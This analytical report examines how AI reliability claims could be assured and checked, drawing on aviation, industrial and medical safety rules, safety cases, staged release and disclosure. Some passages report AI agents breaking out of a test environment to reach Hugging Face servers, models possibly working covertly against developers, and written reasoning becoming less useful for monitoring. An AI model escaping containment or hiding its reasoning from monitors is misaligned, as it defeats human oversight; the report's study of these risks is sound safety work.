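*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that set out to double its output with AI. Proposed code changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
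| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer left comments in about as many reviews as before but approved twice as many changes without comment. The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, that measure misses faults that nobody has noticed yet, and the study covers one company without random assignment. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also described fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI to help with reviewing did not report less difficulty keeping up.

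The benefits agency can measure its examiners' performance by adding test claims with known errors to their queues and counting how many errors they catch. The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones, because obvious mistakes would make examiners look better than they are. With the specified limit of 25 decisions a day per examiner and 240 working days a year, the agency needs about 333 examiners to handle two million claims a year. Raising the daily limit to 50 would halve the salary cost, but the catch rate measured at 25 would no longer apply.

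## How do industries with binding safety rules decide that a system may be used?

In aviation, industrial control and medicine, makers must show that a system meets a preset target before people may rely on it. Their evidence includes test results and records of how engineers designed and checked the system (process evidence). Companies also report failures once the system is in use. Much of this would work for AI. The main exception is the practice of tracing each requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it, because a learned system has no such lines.

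### Three sets of rules

Most makers of airliner software follow DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as one way to comply with its rules. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that keep machinery and industrial plants safe. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices.

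| | Aviation software | Industrial control | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, for each way a system could cause one; no figure for the software itself | One of four bands of failure probability | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, or equivalence to a device already on sale |
| Evidence | Up to 71 objectives for planning, design, coding and testing | Hazard analysis, hardware failure data, prescribed development methods, tests, sometimes operating history | Risk analysis, software records, laboratory tests and, for the riskiest devices, usually clinical trials |
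| Who checks | The FAA, often through company employees whom it has authorised | An assessor, who at the highest level must come from a separate organisation | FDA reviewers, or accredited outsiders for some devices |
| Changes | The maker analyses what a change affects, and the FAA approves major ones | The plant reviews the change before it restarts | The maker files a new submission, unless the change is minor or follows an agreed plan |
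| After a failure | The maker reports listed failures within 24 hours; the FAA can order repairs or ground a fleet | US chemical plants must start an investigation within 48 hours and can face fines | The maker reports deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, usually within 30 days; recalls may follow |

Aviation engineers start by asking what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed. The severity of that effect determines the software's level, from E (no effect on safety) to A (catastrophic). The level determines how many objectives the software has to meet, with 26 for level D and 71 for level A. Someone other than the developer has to check that level A software meets 30 of its 71 objectives.

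At level A, testers also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose reverse thrust engages only if the aircraft is on the ground and the throttle is idle. Three tests are enough, one with both conditions true and two with only one condition false. If the result stays the same when either condition becomes false, the code or the requirement has an error.

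None of this proves that level A software causes a catastrophe less than once in a billion hours. Nobody could run a test that long, so DO-178C has no failure rates for software and relies on a disciplined process. A separate FAA rule limits the damage from remaining faults by requiring that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. The benefits office's mailing software would break this rule because it can by itself send a wrongful denial, which the agency classes as catastrophic.

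The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much depends on the first step. Its flight-control software could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing had graded an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The software followed its specification, but two aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and the FAA grounded the fleet for 20 months. The benefits agency similarly assumes that its examiners will notice and correct errors.

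IEC 61508 bases reliability requirements on the risk that people will tolerate. Suppose a tank would overflow once every ten years without a safety valve, and one overflow every 5,000 years is tolerable. The valve may fail on no more than one demand in 500, which puts it in safety integrity level (SIL) 2.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for systems needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for systems needed more often |
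|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^−2 to 10^−1 | 10^−6 to 10^−5 |
| SIL 2 | 10^−3 to 10^−2 | 10^−7 to 10^−6 |
| SIL 3 | 10^−4 to 10^−3 | 10^−8 to 10^−7 |
| SIL 4 | 10^−5 to 10^−4 | 10^−9 to 10^−8 |

(Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 limit as 10^−5, which is the bottom of the band in the middle column. The limit is 10^−4.)

The benefits agency handles an average of about 228 claims an hour over the whole year, so an agent that exactly met the target of one wrongful denial in 10,000 claims would wrongly deny a claim every 44 hours. That is more than 2,000 times the SIL 1 limit in the right-hand column, even though one in 10,000 looks like the threshold for SIL 4. The levels are meant for physical injury, and the agency is not required to use them, but the comparison shows that estimating how often a system will fail requires the number of demands as well as the probability of failure on each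 one.

These figures mainly suit hardware, which fails at random. For software, the level determines which development methods engineers should use. The 2010 edition lists AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. The standard is not itself a law, but the Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires good engineering practice in US chemical plants and has recognised a related standard for the process industries as an example.

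The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk and sets no general limit on failure rates for any class. The maker of a class III device, such as a pacemaker, usually needs clinical trials. Most class II devices reach the market after the maker shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

A binding rule can permit a learned system that makes frequent mistakes. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting them. Before the trial, the maker set thresholds requiring the program to detect more than 85% of patients with the disease and clear more than 82.5% of those without it. Among 900 patients at ten primary-care sites, the rates were 87.2% and 90.7%. The program therefore missed about one in eight patients with the disease, but many people with diabetes never get the yearly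 eye examination they need. The FDA also limited the authorisation to narrow conditions, including the use of one camera model.

### What carries over to learned systems

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) compares the best accuracy in a well-known image-recognition test, 97%, with an error rate of 10^−9, which it calls a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The test's 3% error rate is 30 million times higher than that baseline. The comparison is rough, because the test counts errors per picture while aviation counts catastrophes per hour, and most misread pictures cause no accident. It also overstates the software's accuracy, because the 2019 study it cites counted a picture as correct if the right label was among the model's five best guesses. With one guess, the study's best model was right about 84% of the time.

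Whatever the exact size of the gap, the committee expects that machine-learning methods alone can't close it. Its main conclusion is that engineers therefore have to design systems that meet the target even though the learned part does not. For example, a car can carry radar for occasions when its camera misreads the road. Alternatively, the system can act on the learned part's answer only when that part reports low uncertainty. This second approach suits the benefits agent less well, because the Princeton agents' stated confidence revealed little about their errors.

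The old methods fail most clearly at tracing requirements. In ordinary software, an auditor can trace any requirement to the code and tests, and any line of code back to the requirement it serves. The benefits office's program for checking earnings is easy to trace because "refuse if earnings exceed the legal limit" corresponds to one comparison and a few tests on either side of the limit. If the agent applies the same rule, no identifiable part of the model corresponds to it.

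The National Academies committee says the specification for a learned component is its set of training examples. It wants engineers to specify how much data a component needs and how the examples must vary. The buyer of a general-purpose language model can't do even that, because the vendor chose the data before the buyer's task existed.

Measuring how much of the code the tests run also loses most of its value for neural networks. A network applies the same few operations to every input, so one request can run nearly every line of the program. Its behavior depends instead on billions of learned numbers. Researchers have proposed counting how many of a network's units a test activates, but a high count doesn't show that the network does what its users need.

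The other practices transfer more easily because severity grades, stated operating conditions, fixed versions, independent checks and duties to report failures do not depend on how software produces its answers. The committee would add a check for inputs outside a component's competence, such as an X-ray of a disease absent from its training data. For the benefits agent, an equivalent would be a form that Congress introduced after the vendor trained the model.

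The committee studied physical systems such as cars, medical robots and the power grid as they stood at the end of 2024, and did not focus on chatbots. It judged that large general-purpose models fell short of safety standards, partly because their size makes their outputs hard to trace. It also found that language models are good at translating plain-language requirements into formal ones, so they may help engineers specify other software.

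Standards bodies have begun to write rules for learned components. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262, which covers hazards from faults, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers AI in functional safety, the field of IEC 61508. It sorts AI technology into three groups according to whether existing standards are enough, could be enough with extra measures, or cannot be met. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements for companies to meet.

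Aviation has moved more slowly. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, set up a joint effort in 2019 and were still drafting ARP6983, a process standard for machine learning, in 2025. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in use. Learning AI is much harder to certify because existing approval methods assume a product that stays the same.

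Frontier models have no comparable standard. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute offered to help the industry develop practices that could later inform one, but said it was not seeking to mandate requirements.

### A safety case for the benefits agent

When engineers can't agree on a list of steps that makes a product safe, a regulator can ask the maker for an argument instead. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define a safety case as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given context. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil and gas installations after a 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, also call for the argument to be defensible,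 which implies that someone will challenge it.

The benefits agency's case would open with its main assertion, that fewer than one claim in 10,000 ends in a wrongful denial under the specified operating conditions. The argument rests on the agency's fault tree, in which a wrongful denial happens only if the agent and the examiner both fail or the mailing software fails alone. The agency would then need evidence for each part, and a list of doubts about that evidence. All the figures are invented.

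| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubts |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrongly recommends denial in 20 of every 10,000 claims | 60 such errors in a test of 30,000 recent claims | The test claims may be easier than next year's |
| Examiners miss 4% of these errors | They missed 160 of 4,000 planted errors | The planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| The mailing software wrongly sends a denial in 0.1 of every 10,000 claims | 20 such letters among last year's two million claims | A later update may have changed the software |
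| Staff would catch a fault that affects many claims before the letters go out | They found one in each of two drills during the one-week hold | The staff knew that a drill was coming |
| The system in use is the one that the agency tested | The contract fixes the version, and the agency checks it daily | The vendor may change the servers that run the model |

The best estimate is again 0.9 wrongful denials per 10,000 claims, which meets the target. But both samples could have been lucky. Allowing for that, the 95% upper bound is about 1.1, so the agency has not shown what it claimed. An official who considered each test report on its own would probably have approved the agent.

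To fix this, the agency could reduce each examiner's daily limit. If a new exercise then showed that examiners missed only 3% of planted errors, the upper bound would be about 0.9. The agency could also withdraw the agent from the claims on which it makes the most mistakes. Even then, no statistical calculation covers the doubts in the last column, so somebody has to investigate each one or sign a statement that the agency accepts it.

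A safety case, like a test result, goes out of date when conditions change. Pan and colleagues would have the agency retest after every change, and the agency should also name which changes reopen the safety case, such as a new income limit or a new type of scanner.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed a similar discipline for an earlier stage, while a model is still being trained. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In such training, a model attempts tasks and software rewards the attempts that score well. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It concedes that matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power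 will be hard, because new levels of capability bring complexity that nobody designed.

*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, lists the guidelines, which cover technical safeguards, company procedures and the investigation of incidents. Before training, staff should imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist all have to approve the run, and engineers must be able to pause it and return to an earlier version. thezvi considers this far better than present practice but doubts that it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, partly because a list of known risks can leave out the one that matters. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it, much as aviation authorities study near misses.

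All three approvers work for the company, whereas an assessor at SIL 4 has to come from outside. OpenAI has since brought in outsiders for part of the work. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims about whether models work covertly against their developers:

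- training did not reward it;
- strong tests do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it inside the company;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These are the middle layer of a safety case. An outsider can look for evidence against each one more easily than against a general assurance that training is safe.

An earlier step, drawing a boundary around the system that safety engineers are responsible for, may be more difficult. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that engineers begin with this step, and that they miss risks if they draw the boundary too tightly and have to answer for things they can't control if they draw it too widely. He argues that anyone who applies this method to highly capable AI soon meets unsolved scientific problems. In the July break-in, for example, a boundary around OpenAI's test environment would have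 left out Hugging Face's servers, which the agents reached.

### When the decision comes first

A company that has already decided to release a product can write a safety case to justify that decision. The best-documented example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for some 30 years. They missed the hazard that destroyed it, and left about 40% of the hazards they listed "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Leveson, the safety engineer whose work Dobbe drew on, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, so she would rather have them try to show that it is dangerous.

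Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, applies the criticism to AI. Under the policy he opposes, a company would have to convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy or halt development. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore rely on judgment under heavy commercial pressure, and dangerous work would continue with "a stamp of approval". He also thinks checks on deployment come too late, since thieves could steal a dangerous model or the methods behind it before deployment.

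OpenAI's proposal partly addresses the point about timing, because it applies during training, but it doesn't address the point about judgment. Westover would prefer immediate limits, such as a six-month delay before companies may use new models for AI research, while scientists work out how to assess the risks. He also says safety cases might pause development for too long, which is hard to reconcile with his prediction that they would not block much. His stronger argument is that without agreed criteria, nobody can predict whether auditors will be too strict or too lenient.

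The benefits agency could reduce the risk of rationalising by writing down in advance what would make it reject the agent. If the limit is 1 and the upper bound comes out at 1.1, the agency has to change the system or admit that it changed the limit. It could also pay a second team to argue that the agent is unsafe. Neither safeguard is available for claims without a measurable threshold, which include most claims about a frontier training run.

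### Release in stages

In a staged release, a system gets more users or permissions only after it has performed well with fewer. Each stage needs a stopping rule, preferably one staff can apply without a meeting. Suppose the benefits agency begins with 10,000 claims that examiners decide without seeing the agent's recommendations. It expects about 20 wrong recommendations to deny. If the agency stops the release at the 30th, an agent that performs as expected has a 2% chance of triggering the rule, and one with twice the expected error rate has a 96% chance.

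A rule that works in a pilot can be unworkable in national use. The agency's specification requires it to stop using the agent on similar claims after any wrongful denial. At two million claims a year, an agent that barely met its target would cause almost four wrongful denials a week. If the agency found them all, it would be shutting off part of the system every other day. A better national rule might be to stop when two wrongful denials have the same cause.

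OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages for the company's models: research in sealed environments, use by employees, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. In the first stage, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring, trains frontier models without live internet access, and has its strongest models try to break out. As a model gains access to more of the outside world, the company depends more on the model's own behaviour. This order is right because engineers have the most evidence about a model when they allow it the most freedom. The weak point is the move to public release, because people outside the company use a model in ways that its employees never tried.

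The company also has a clear stopping rule for training. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), automated monitors are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false positive, so the burden of proof is on the people who want to continue. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers. The attack on Hugging Face lasted for days, so a response within an hour would be a large improvement, provided that the monitors detect the problem.

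After release, companies need reports from the field. If the reports don't include a measure of use, Pan and colleagues would use them to classify causes, not to calculate rates. The FDA warns of the same limit in its public database of device problems, because many problems go unreported and nobody knows how often people used each device. Software vendors have an advantage because their servers can count every request.

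Regulators can act on a single incident. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. California suspended the company's permits for driverless cars that month, and Cruise then recalled the software in 950 vehicles.

Rules on updates are the hardest to apply to AI, because a vendor may want to change a model every few weeks. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA a partial solution by letting a maker submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan states what the maker expects to change, how it will test each change and what effect the change should have. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission.

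The benefits agency could write such a plan into its contract. The plan might allow the vendor to retrain the document reader on a new kind of scan if the new version makes no more mistakes than the old one on 5,000 practice pages. Replacing the language model would fall outside the plan and reopen the safety case. Some agents change themselves by storing what they learn. Pan and colleagues would treat every such change that the system keeps as a numbered repair that engineers must requalify and monitor.

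### Should frontier AI meet the same norms?

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, and Sarah Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that general-purpose models in military and safety-critical systems should meet the risk thresholds that already apply there. They trace these thresholds to the first analyses of nuclear systems during the Cold War. They object to what they call "safety revisionism", in which AI companies and AI safety groups have cited an arms race and speculative dangers to replace the thresholds with looser standards, although nobody gave these companies and groups authority to decide how much risk to human life is acceptable.

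The developers' own wording supports the complaint about thresholds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. The framework mainly covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it sets no maximum acceptable probability for them. Aviation regulators do set one for the loss of a single airliner. An internal group advises OpenAI on the safeguards, and the company's leaders can reject its advice.

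David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and published an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He wants AI laboratories to run like "nuclear-power plants or busy airports", with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a catastrophe, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is 'Broken'*. He argues that releasing models and then fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes safety documentation modelled on that of nuclear energy, aviation software and healthcare.

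There are three main objections. First, a general-purpose model has no fixed function from which to derive a target. Second, the evidence these industries require may be impossible to produce, in which case a rule demanding it would amount to a ban. Third, delay can cause harm. If the FDA had required the eye-disease program to miss fewer than one patient in a million, the requirement would have protected nobody and left many people unexamined.

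The last objection is wrong about the norms, because safety regulators set targets for functions and their consequences, not for technologies. The software that plays films on a seat-back screen is usually level E, and DO-178C sets no requirements for it. An AI model that drafts routine emails could reasonably get similar treatment, even if the same model in a flight computer had to meet level A. Khlaaf and West's position is therefore well supported when AI takes over a function that already has a threshold, since the risk to passengers is the same whichever software flies the aircraft.

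AI developers face a harder case with functions that no regulator has graded, such as an agent with open-ended access to the internet. If the worst plausible result is a long regional power outage, the aviation approach would require that the outage be very unlikely and that no single failure could cause it. Nobody can currently demonstrate either for a frontier model. The aviation industry also learned much of what it knows from crashes, each of which harmed a limited number of people. A developer that can't show that a failure of its agent would do similarly limited harm could restrict the agent's access until it can, or ask the public to accept a risk that nobody has measured.

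## What must be disclosed for a reliability claim to be checked?

To check a claim that an AI agent is "99% reliable", an outsider needs to know the version of the system, the operating conditions, the sample of tasks, the number of runs, the definition of failure, all the failures testers found, and the incidents since release. Federal practice moved away from such openness in 2026. In November, the government's framework for reviewing the most capable models was still secret, and its AI testing centre had stopped publishing results.

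### Seven items

Suppose a vendor tells the benefits agency that its agent is 99% reliable. Each row below names one item the vendor might not disclose and describes a disappointing situation in which the 99% figure would still be true.

| Missing item | What "99%" might mean |
|---|---|
| System version | The score belongs to a model that the vendor has since replaced. |
| Operating conditions | The agent succeeds on 99% of typed files, but most of the agency's files are scans. |
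| Task sample | The agent got 99 of 100 claims right, so its failure rate could be as high as 4.7%. With 9,900 right out of 10,000, the bound would be 1.2%. |
| Number of runs | The agent had three attempts at each claim, and the vendor counted a success if any of them worked. It may succeed in only 79% of single attempts. |
| Failure definition | The agent referred 300 of 1,000 claims to a person and got 693 of the other 700 right. |
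| All failures found | The vendor ran ten tests of 100 claims and published the best. An agent that is right 97% of the time has an 89% chance of scoring at least 99% in one of them. |
| Later incidents | The agent did score 99%, but it has failed more often since Congress changed a form. |

The agency needs to know the exact model version, because a product name can cover more than one model. Zvi's *AI #195* lists GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol among OpenAI's new models in November 2026, so a vendor that says it uses "GPT-6.2" could mean either. The agency also needs the vendor's instructions to the model and a list of the tools connected to it.

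A list of failures is more useful with records of what the agent did. Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the Princeton study, told the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*) that an agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake in the process.

Princeton University researchers recommended a scheme like aviation's confidential reporting system for incidents after release, with a standard label for the kind of unreliability behind each incident. Ten agencies might each see one odd refusal and dismiss it. If all ten labeled it "same request, different answer", somebody could notice the shared problem.

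Outsiders who can use a system can sometimes check a reliability claim without any disclosure. The Princeton researchers mention that ten journalists asked New York City's official chatbot the same question in 2024 and got different wrong answers. Ten people were enough because the chatbot failed so often. To find a failure that occurs once in 10,000 claims, outsiders would need the agency's records.

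### What developers and testers publish

Developers of frontier models usually publish a system card, a document that describes a new model's abilities, safety tests and known problems. Even an excellent card has two gaps for a buyer. It describes the model at release, so it can't include later incidents unless the developer updates it. It also covers the developer's own tests, but the benefits agency will run the model with different tools on different tasks.

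Indices that score developers on transparency can help a buyer compare companies, but a total score can mislead. A company that published six of the seven items but withheld its failures, the item a buyer most needs, would still score well on a simple count.

The Princeton study discloses everything on the list except later incidents, since its agents were doing exercises and not serving customers. Readers could find the mistake in its consistency formula because the group had published the formula.

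A company can hire an outside evaluator without making any of the seven items public. Under the Accord, reports go to a committee of the company's board. AI companies can also limit their evaluators' access or dismiss them, according to the Associated Press. An evaluator in that position may still do honest work, as METR seems to have done when its post needed OpenAI's approval, but a reader can't tell what a dismissed evaluator would have found.

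As a customer, the federal government has asked for some disclosure. Under the Action Plan, companies that sell language models to agencies would have to show that the models are "objective". *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that this would involve disclosing prompts, specifications and evaluations. An agency that asked for this material could also use much of it to check reliability.

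### The seven-page framework

Executive Order 14409 called for a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Officials finished it at the end of July 2026 and discussed it at the White House a few days later with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the administration did not plan to publish the framework. On 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported that it was still unpublished.

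By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy filed the suit on 1 September to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the arrangement. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

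The refusal came in a letter of 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a post on a small news blog, summarises the index attached to the letter. Officials had found 30 records and withheld all of them in full.

| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged advice and deliberation |
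| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026, which officials cite for the legal authority | 7 | Privileged advice and deliberation |
| 28 emails and letters naming "trusted partners" cleared for early access to a model | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The framework is seven pages long, which leaves little room for a set of test questions, so much of it is probably procedure, such as who submits what and when. The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the secret parts, and officials said the framework had no such part. That answer seems at odds with an earlier comment quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. When the suit began, a White House spokesperson said, "Just because things are unclassified,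 that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds for withholding the framework.

The public knows about the review only through unnamed sources. According to Nolan, officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments where staff log all access. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, though one person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. The framework appears to exclude models that developers let anyone download.

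These reports mention only two of the seven items, the version and the operating conditions. "Close to launch-ready" also allows a developer to change a model between the review and the launch. Although the review covers cyber capability rather than reliability, a finding that a model falls below a cyber threshold needs the same supporting facts. If testers gave the model one attempt at each task, for example, they might miss a break-in that works one time in five.

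### Evaluations without reports

CAISI had reported about 40 evaluations by May 2026. In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out the executive order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributes this to people familiar with the matter, who also said CAISI was still testing models internally. The White House had already told CAISI to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI.

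In November the Associated Press reported that the centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), was still not publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

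Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They may be right, and better-funded tests might make the government safer, but a buyer who never sees the results would not benefit. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where federal researchers crash new cars into walls and publish the data, so a family can compare models before buying one.

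### One official, two jobs

Under the executive order, the director of the NSA sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside has the position and expertise to catch errors.

Suppose the threshold is 70 points on some test and a new model scores 71. The director might then raise the threshold to 75, for good or bad reasons. The model would no longer be covered, and the public would not know that the threshold had changed. If the threshold were published, or a second body applied it, the director could still change it but would have to explain why.

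The Federation proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. These are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon. They have secure buildings, staff with security clearances and experience in cybersecurity, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services. The Federation accepts that this would add time and cost.

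The proposal deals better with developers' influence than with the government's. The laboratories already work under contract to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. An assessor might hesitate to tell its main customer that the customer's threshold makes no sense. Still, a second team that reruns the tests would catch honest mistakes, which are probably more common than dishonesty.

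### What secrecy protects

The best reason for secrecy is that a public cyber test would help attackers. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the order but accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from learning which exploits the government can detect. A Semafor columnist adds that the review gives the government a head start on new offensive and defensive techniques, which it would want to keep private anyway.

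This justifies withholding the test items, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the procedure. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) makes the same distinction. Its 28 signatories, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, accept that officials may have to withhold some portions of the framework, but ask for its standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

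Secrecy can also stop developers from training their models to pass, but developers attended the briefing and already know more than anyone else outside government. Hickok expects them to learn their own models' scores too. A company whose first model scored 72 and was covered, and whose second scored 68 and was not, would know roughly where the threshold is. To prevent training to the test, keeping the questions from developers is more useful than keeping the framework from everyone else. Epoch does something similar with FrontierMath, describing the benchmark publicly but withholding some of the problems from OpenAI.

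Trade secrets are a third reason. The government says it derived the names of the trusted partners from confidential customer lists, and a company may well not want its competitors to see who its customers are. To address this, the Federation proposes that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so that a hospital network could find out whether it qualifies without learning who else has access.

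The Semafor columnist also doubts that there is much to hide yet, because the science of testing these models is so immature. If he is right, the public is missing little by not seeing the framework. But immature tests are the most likely to contain mistakes, and readers can't correct a method they can't see. Smaller developers complain that if only the largest companies know the rules, customers may come to prefer "government-approved" models when other developers had no fair chance to submit theirs.

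An assessor with a security clearance could make a secret test partly checkable. Suppose the government has 2,000 graded test results, and the assessor regrades 300 of them, chosen at random, and finds no mistakes. The assessor could announce with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the grades are wrong, without revealing any questions. The public would still have to trust the government's choice of questions, unless the assessor reviewed that too. Hickok points out that the order doesn't even require an unclassified summary for Congress.

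None of these reasons applies to most claims about ordinary reliability. The benefits agency must keep the medical records in its test files private, but an attacker gains little from knowing that the agent wrongly denied three claims in 30,000. The agency could publish all seven items and describe its sample by age, language and type of claim.

### Looking inside the model

Outsiders can learn from disclosure what happened in the tests. The hope is that interpretability would also help them learn something about cases nobody tested. The Action Plan recommended interpretability research, and ARI's summary of the plan calls unpredictability unacceptable in defence systems. Neither document specifies how much understanding of a model would count as evidence that it is reliable.

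An engineer can read the benefits office's ordinary program for checking earnings and know how it treats every possible claim, but nobody can read a language model that way. Researchers can run a more limited test by finding a pattern in the model's internal numbers that correlates with some feature of the input, suppressing that pattern, and seeing whether the answer changes.

Suppose they find a pattern that is active when a claim is in Spanish. They suppress it in 1,000 Spanish claims, and the agent's recommendation changes in 30. The agency would learn that the language of a claim can affect the outcome, so it should test more Spanish claims. To find out how many of the 30 original recommendations were wrong, it would still need examiners to decide those claims again.

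An internal pattern might also serve as a warning. Suppose a signal flagged 2% of claims, and those contained half of the agent's 20 errors per 10,000. Examiners could then find ten errors by rereading 200 files, while they would expect to find 0.4 in 200 files picked at random. Such a signal would be far more useful than the stated confidence of the Princeton agents. But the claim that it catches half of the errors is also a reliability claim, and an outsider would need the same seven items to check it. The Princeton researchers also suggest looking at cruder signs, such as a sudden change in how often an agent calls its tools. They list this as a research topic, not a proven method, but the agency could try it without access to the model's internals.

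Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning is much easier to read than their internal numbers. It has already exposed some problems. For example, GPT-5.2's reasoning included a detail that could only have come from outside the task. However, a model's answer may depend on something it never writes down. OpenAI reported in 2026 that the written reasoning of its newest model at the time had become less useful for monitoring. A lack of warning signs in that model's reasoning is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for an earlier model.

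The agency could measure this for its own agent by taking 200 practice claims that the agent decides correctly, adding another person's earnings record to each, and keeping the claims where the recommendation changes. If the recommendation changed in 80 claims and the written reasoning mentioned the added record in only 60 of them, an examiner who relied on the reasoning could not tell what caused the change in the other 20.

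## Which reliability and transparency duties can be enforced today?

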